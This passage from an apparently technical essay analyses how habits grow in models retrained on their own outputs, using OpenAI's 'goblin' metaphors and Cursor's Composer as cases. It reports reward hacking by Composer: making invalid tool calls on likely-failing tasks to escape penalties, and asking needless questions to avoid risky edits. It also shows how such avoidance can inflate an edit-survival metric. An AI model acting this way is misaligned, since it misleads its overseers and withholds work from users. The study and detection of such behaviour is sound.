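When the developer keeps everything, each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so the habit takes roughly a thousand rounds to appear in most of the data. The original examples also become a smaller part of the total and eventually stop restraining the habit. If every new batch also contains a fixed share of human data, the loop has the same resting point as the mixing equation, because at that point the habit is exactly as common in a new batch as in the existing data. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that even without selection, accumulation cannot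 improve the model from round to round.

Turgeman and Tirer work out how much new real data an accumulating loop needs. Their model estimates the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from a pool of real and synthetic samples, without knowing which are which. For each round, they multiply the real share of the new batch by that batch's share of the whole pool. The estimates converge to the true values exactly when the sum of these products grows without limit. Any constant, nonzero share of real data meets this condition. With batches of equal size, the real share can shrink towards zero, but only very slowly. A share proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds shrinks too fast.

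Even if no real data arrives after the first round, the expected squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its initial value, though it doesn't fall to zero. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each new batch is synthetic. Above half, convergence slows as the synthetic share grows. By a rough calculation from their set-up, halving the squared error requires doubling the total number of rounds when most of each batch is real, and multiplying it by about 32 when only 10% is.

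The useful share is higher in other recent results. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) studies regression models that train on new real responses alongside responses from the previous model. In all the settings it analyses, the lowest error comes from giving the real responses at least half the weight. A smaller share would be less accurate but could still prevent collapse.

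*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that preventing collapse requires more human data than an earlier analysis implied. The paper's guarantee depends on how rare the rarest output is in the human data. If the only two outputs are traces with and without the habit, and people show the habit 5% of the time, the guarantee requires more than 800 human examples for every synthetic one. Yet with perfect training and a sampling temperature of 1, any positive share of human data would bring the rate back to 5%. The guarantee therefore gives a sufficient amount of human data, and the minimum can be far lower.

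Sampling temperature, which Marchi and colleagues include in their model, affects where a habit settles. At a temperature of 0.7, a two-way habit with R = 1 does not return to g. With 20% human data and g = 5%, the habit's share of the training data settles at about 1.1%, almost all of it from the human examples.

### What counts as fresh human data

All these results treat α as a single known number, but its value depends on whether the developer counts examples or tokens. Suppose a training set holds 2,000 human examples of 500 tokens each and 8,000 agent traces of 4,500 tokens each. People supplied 20% of the examples but only 2.7% of the tokens.

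For a choice that occurs once per example, such as whether to ask before editing, the relevant α depends on how training weights the data. If every token counts equally, the choice counts as much in a long trace as in a short human example, and α is 20%. If training gives every example equal weight and divides that weight among its tokens, the choice counts nine times as much in a short human example as in a long trace, and the effective α is 69%. For a stock phrase that can appear anywhere in the text, the human share of tokens is a better measure of α.

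The developer can also raise α without collecting more data by giving human examples more weight. Doubling their weight raises a 20% share to one third. With R = 1.5 and g = 5%, this lowers the resting rate from 45% to 19%.

The theorems require reference data from a source that does not change with the latest model. The data does not always have to be new. Bertrand and colleagues show that reusing the same real data can keep retraining stable, and Ferbach and colleagues reused real photographs in their image run. The data doesn't have to be human either, since Ferbach and colleagues also allow outputs from the initial model.

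Reuse does have drawbacks. A fixed set of 1,000 examples might contain a habit at a rate of 4% or 6% when the rate among people in general is 5%. Reusing the set repeats that error every round, while drawing new examples each round averages such errors out. If the set contains no example of a rare habit, the developer is in effect training with g = 0 for that habit. An old set also lacks examples of tasks that people have only recently started giving to the model.

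Text that people submit may come from a model. Suppose a developer counts one third of the data as human, but the current model wrote half of that third. If this text is an unselected sample of the model's output, the mixture has the same resting point as one with 20% human data. With R = 1.5 and g = 5%, the habit then rests at 45%, compared with 19% if the whole third were human. If people kept the text because they liked it, it has been selected too, and the habit rests at 54%.

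Removing copied text might not solve the problem, because models can also influence what people write themselves. Wei and colleagues cite findings that writing with a model's help changes people's tone and vocabulary and makes their work more similar. If people adopt the model's habit, g rises along with h, and the human data gradually stops holding the habit back.

The human data must also cover the situations in which the habit occurs. If a model can distinguish kinds of request, the mixing equation applies to each kind separately. If a data set is 20% human overall but all the human examples are ordinary conversation, α is zero for agent tasks, and a habit with R above 1 can spread to every agent trace. Human examples from other tasks might still have some effect, but none of these experiments tested that for agents.

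Even human data about the right tasks can leave out the habit. A project's history shows the code that programmers finally wrote, but rarely whether they asked a colleague a question first. Examples that leave this out give no evidence either way about the habit, so they should not count towards α for it.

Wei and colleagues show how much the choice of reference data matters. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the image generator's output, even though users initially preferred airplanes. They compared reference data split equally among all ten classes with reference data drawn almost entirely from those four.

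| Reference data | Its share of the training set | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten classes equally | 50% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| All ten classes equally | 80% | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Mostly the four classes | 33% | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The selected data met the target with a smaller share of reference data than either equal mix needed. Each of the four classes made up 24.3% of the reference data, so that data gave each class about 8% of the training mix (0.33 × 24.3%), whatever users picked.

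The same method worked less well for news texts written by GPT-2. The researchers wanted world news to make up at least 15% of the output. When the reference data covered four topics equally, world news reached only about 12%, whether the reference share was 50% or 90%. When they raised world news to 44% of the reference data, with the reference share at 90%, it reached 14% of the output. GPT-2 did not produce the topics equally even when it trained only on an equal mix, so its own bias mattered more here than the amount of reference data.

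## Two production cases held against the conditions

In 2026, OpenAI and Cursor each described habits that had grown in models they were training. OpenAI's models used more and more goblin metaphors. Cursor's coding agent avoided penalties by making invalid tool calls and by asking questions instead of editing. Neither company published the acceptance rates needed to calculate R, but both gave enough detail to check some of the other conditions.

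### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company was checking the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

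GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and a second analysis found that most of it came from one setting. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which put extra instructions in the system prompt. The "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as any other response. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for each personality:

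| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions rose under that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

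Some model outputs also went into later fine-tuning data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. They were more frequent in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.5 never had that personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause.

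OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, it added an instruction not to mention creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), Wired reported the instruction on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

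### The goblins, condition by condition

The evidence for over-representation is fairly good. The audit compared outputs for the same task, so goblins can't have been linked to higher rewards merely because they appeared in easy tasks. However, 76.2% is the share of datasets with a positive difference, and OpenAI gives neither the size of the difference nor the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets consistent with that percentage is 21, with 16 positive. If the reward had been neutral and the 21 datasets independent, 16 or more would be positive by chance about 1.3% of the time.

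Whether the reward was wrong depends on its aim. If the aim was playful language, a goblin metaphor was partly what the reward was for, and the habit had merit. If the aim was a good answer with some wit, the reward gave too much credit for an easy way of sounding witty. OpenAI calls the high reward for creature metaphors unintended, but also says that a single "little goblin" could be charming. Repetition made the metaphor annoying, and a reward that scores one output at a time can't detect repetition across outputs. Users probably liked the metaphor less as it spread, while the reward continued to favour it.

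The habit also spread beyond the setting in which training rewarded it, but how far is less clear. In the product figures, mentions rose about 40-fold under the Nerdy prompt but only 1.6-fold under the default personality, so the rise was not proportional. These figures don't contradict what OpenAI saw during training, because they compare two finished models that differ in many other ways. Partial transfer would also fit later experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where a trained goblin habit spread widely from some system prompts and stayed mostly local to others.

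The role of the reused outputs is the weakest part of the account. Finding many creature words in the fine-tuning data doesn't show that they were over-represented relative to the model's outputs. If the data had been a random sample of those outputs, with their prompts, reuse would only have preserved the habit at the level the reward had raised it to.

Reuse could have amplified the habit if OpenAI removed the personality instructions from the fine-tuning data. Suppose the data contained Nerdy and other responses in the same proportions as the product. Nerdy responses would make up 2.5% of the examples and show the habit at 78 times the ordinary rate. The average rate in the data would then be 0.025 × 78 + 0.975 × 1, or about 2.9 times the ordinary rate, and a model that reproduced the data faithfully would show the habit at that average rate in ordinary responses. OpenAI doesn't say whether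 it kept the instructions.

GPT-5.5 may have picked up the habit from the reward, from the fine-tuning data or from both. Training four versions of the model, with the reward, the creature examples, both or neither, would separate the two effects. OpenAI reports no such comparison. It also gives no figures for human data, so neither α nor g is known. People write about goblins, so g is above zero, but it is probably far below the rate under the Nerdy prompt.

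The filter sets the acceptance rate of traces with creature words to zero, including those that answer a question about folklore. It doesn't remove the playful style that accompanied the words, and earlier experiments showed that training on related behaviour can bring back a habit that the data excludes. The Codex instruction lowers the habit's rate in new traces but doesn't change the model's parameters. If OpenAI later trained on those traces with the instruction deleted, the lower rate could carry over to ordinary use. A model trained entirely after the remedies were introduced would test them better, but OpenAI's account includes no results from one.

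There is some independent evidence that the habit was real. The online post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a service where people compare chatbots. Arena had charted how often successive GPT models used creature words in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed those words.

The post's own tests found few goblins. In one, five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 each answered a question about fantasy and adventure ten times. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins once each, and the later models never did. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* counts this as evidence that the goblins are not an artefact of training on human preferences. But ten answers are too few to detect a rare habit. If 1% of a model's answers mentioned goblins, ten answers would contain none about 90% of the time. The tests also didn't use the Nerdy prompt.

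### How Composer escaped penalties

Composer is the model behind Cursor's coding agent. Jackson and colleagues describe a loop in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs tests and releases the new version. Each round takes about five hours. At that pace, a habit with an R of 1.05 that started in 5% of traces would appear in most traces after 13 days, compared with about five years at one round a month. The habit would probably spread more slowly in practice, because a single reinforcement learning update rarely fits the accepted traces completely.

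Cursor's agent, Composer, calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples in which a tool call was invalid. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never received a negative reward.

Cursor doesn't publish its reward values, but assumed values can illustrate the incentive. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a discarded trace counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, a real attempt earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average.

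| Chance of success | Average reward for a real attempt | Reward for a broken call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 |

A broken call earns more reward on average than a real attempt when the chance of success is below 50%. A harsher penalty for failure would raise this threshold, to 75% if the penalty were −3.

The model learns nothing from the discarded trace. Broken calls become more common because training makes failed attempts less probable and shifts some of that probability to broken calls. In the earlier toy model, the average update to the habit's log odds is h(1 − h)(1 − 2p), where h is the current share of broken calls. With h at 10% and p at 20%, the update is +0.054, an increase.

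Training only on accepted traces has the opposite effect. Suppose the model makes 100 broken calls and 900 real attempts on hard tasks, and users accept 180 of the attempts. The next training set consists of those 180 traces, so it contains no broken calls. The habit's acceptance rate is zero, so R is zero and a faithful learner drops the habit. In this kind of loop, discarding a trace has the same effect as rejecting it. Discarding traces helps a habit only if training also learns from penalties.

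Cursor's fix was to include broken tool calls as negative examples. A broken call with a reward of −1 would be worse than a real attempt with any chance of success.

A similar choice arises when an attempt exceeds the maximum length. Some researchers exclude such attempts from training, but Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites one group that found that excluding them made outputs grow too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from excluding them at small scale and kept them in.

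### Questions instead of edits

The second Composer habit is a real instance of asking before editing. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues report that it therefore learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. They want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to put off edits never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

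The assumed rewards, with a question counting as 0, don't explain the quirk, because the model would ask only on tasks where an edit had less than a 50% chance of success. Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly subtract the average reward before each update, and this would make the model ask more often if the average covered only traces with edits. The model would then learn to ask on any task with a below-average chance of success. As it stopped editing on those tasks, the average for the rest would rise, and more tasks would fall below it. If chances of success were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, their average would start at 50%, rise to 75% once the model had stopped editing on the lower half, and then rise to 87.5%.

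Questions had a missing label rather than a wrong one. The reward function penalized bad edits but not unhelpful questions, so the only failures left unpenalized were those that came with the habit. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring the edit rate and changed the reward function until the rate was stable. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new function.

Cursor also describes more general safeguards for Composer 2. Its researchers watch for new behaviours during training and sometimes add rewards to counter them. In one case the model began leaving long reasoning in code comments, and in another it began using only the terminal. The company penalises poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished, and tests whether the model avoids editing when a user only asks a question.

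Cursor also leaves out GRPO's step of dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group of attempts, because this step greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when all attempts are equally correct. This matters for habits that don't affect success. Suppose every attempt is correct, but half score 1.01 and half 1.00 because of a stylistic detail. The standard deviation is 0.005, so dividing by it turns the gap of 0.01 into 2. The gap would also become 2 if half the attempts were right and scored 1 while the others scored 0. With the division, training would therefore favour the detail as strongly as it favours correctness elsewhere.

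Penalizing a whole session is also an imprecise way to discourage one bad step. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a later method that adds written feedback aimed at a specific behaviour, such as a bad tool call.

### Do real users expose such tricks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want their work done, so each attempted hack exposes a flaw in the training system.

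Their examples only partly support this. They say they caught the questions through monitoring and do not say that users complained. The argument also holds only for failures that users can see. Kongsilp's simulated customers, for example, thanked the agent for failed work, and a user may find a clarifying question sensible without knowing that the agent would have asked it regardless.

In a live comparison, an improved Composer 1.5 made edits that were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Both results are encouraging, but if the first measure counts only edits, an agent can raise it by avoiding risky ones. Suppose an agent makes one edit per request, and 90% of edits survive on 60 easy requests and 40% on 40 hard ones, so 70 of 100 survive. If the agent asks a question on every hard request instead, 54 of 60 edits survive. The survival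 rate rises from 70% to 90%, although users keep 16 fewer edits. Reporting surviving edits per request as well would show this drop. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they counted, or whether the comparison came before or after the fix.

### Estimating the conditions from logs

A developer can look for such habits before they become obvious. This requires logging every trace, including rejected and discarded ones, along with its request, its system prompt and whether it was selected.

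The first task is to mark which traces show the habit. A word search can find mentions of goblins, but detecting whether the model asked before editing requires a judge model or a person to read the trace. False alarms matter most for rare habits. Suppose 5% of traces show a habit, and users accept 55% of those and 50% of the others. If the marker catches every trace with the habit but also flags 5% of those without it, nearly half of the flagged traces would be false alarms, and the measured gap in acceptance would shrink from 5 points to 2.6.

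The developer then compares acceptance with and without the habit for each kind of request. To combine the results, they can divide the number of accepted traces with the habit by the number users would have accepted at the rates for traces without it. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, users accepted 358 traces with a question. At the rates for traces without one, they would have accepted 260 (80 easy and 180 hard). The combined ratio is 358/260, or 1.38, whereas the pooled figures gave 0.68.

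How many traces this takes depends on the gap and on how common the habit is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

7.85 × (a_H(1 − a_H) + a_N(1 − a_N) × h/(1 − h)) / (a_H − a_N)²

traces with the habit. For acceptance rates of 55% and 50% and a habit at 5%, this comes to about 820 traces with the habit, or some 16,000 in all. A gap of one point, 51% against 50%, would take more than 400,000.

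These figures are for independent traces. If each user contributes 20 traces, and acceptance is correlated at 0.1 between traces from the same user, the required number rises by a factor of 2.9, to about 48,000 for the five-point gap. Testing many habits also produces false alarms, since about five of every 100 neutral phrases would pass the 5% test by chance. A stricter test that corrects for 100 comparisons would need about 2.4 times as many traces.

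An experiment can require fewer sessions. The developer could instruct the model to ask first in a random half of sessions and not to ask in the other half. Detecting the same five-point gap would take about 3,100 sessions, and differences between users or requests could explain the result only by chance. However, the experiment would measure the effect of questions the model asks when instructed to, which may be less apt than the ones it asks unprompted.

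R can depend on whether discarded traces are counted. Suppose 500 traces show a habit and the logging system discards 200 of them. Users accept 180 of the remaining 300, or 60%, and half of the 9,500 traces without the habit. Counting only the traces that users judged gives an R of 1.2. But only 180 of the original 500 enter the training set, so a_H is 36% and R is 0.72. The 1.2 reflects how users judge the habit, while the 0.72 predicts the next training set if the developer trains only on accepted traces.

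Public data on coding agents is useful mainly for choosing which kinds of request to compare. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) compares merged and unmerged pull requests (proposed code changes) on features including task type, with 11 categories such as bug fixes, documentation and tests, and whether automated checks passed. Habits such as asking first are harder to study this way because a pull request doesn't necessarily include the session that produced it.

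A rejection isn't always a judgment of the work either, since the same paper lists cases in which the reviewer abandoned the pull request. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), which inspects 654 rejected pull requests, points out that people use different agents for different purposes, which can lead to different failure patterns. Comparing habits across agents could therefore confuse the effect of a habit with the effect of the tasks.

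To separate merit from label errors, the developer still needs an audit of true outcomes. They can draw random samples from four groups, accepted and rejected traces with and without the habit, and scale the results up to the size of each group. The checkers should not know what the user decided. For the earlier example in which a question makes users more lenient and R is 1.2, the audit might give these estimates:

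| | Traces | Truly successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the habit, accepted | 300 | 225 (75%) |
| With the habit, rejected | 200 | 25 (12.5%) |
| Without it, accepted | 4,750 | 4,275 (90%) |
| Without it, rejected | 4,750 | 475 (10%) |

Half of the traces succeed whether or not the assistant begins with a question, and users accept 90% of the successes either way. But they accept 75 of the 250 failures that began with a question (30%) and only 475 of the other 4,750 (10%). The R of 1.2 therefore comes entirely from users' leniency toward failures that began with a question. Without the rejected traces, the developer would see only that accepted work succeeds less often when the assistant asks first, and couldn't calculate the error rates.

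The developer should record α and g separately for each kind of request, and note which human examples could have shown the habit. The developer can then use this information and R in the mixing equation to forecast the resting rate. If the next model's rate differs clearly from the rate in its training data, the developer should check the training step and the sampling settings as well as the acceptance rule.
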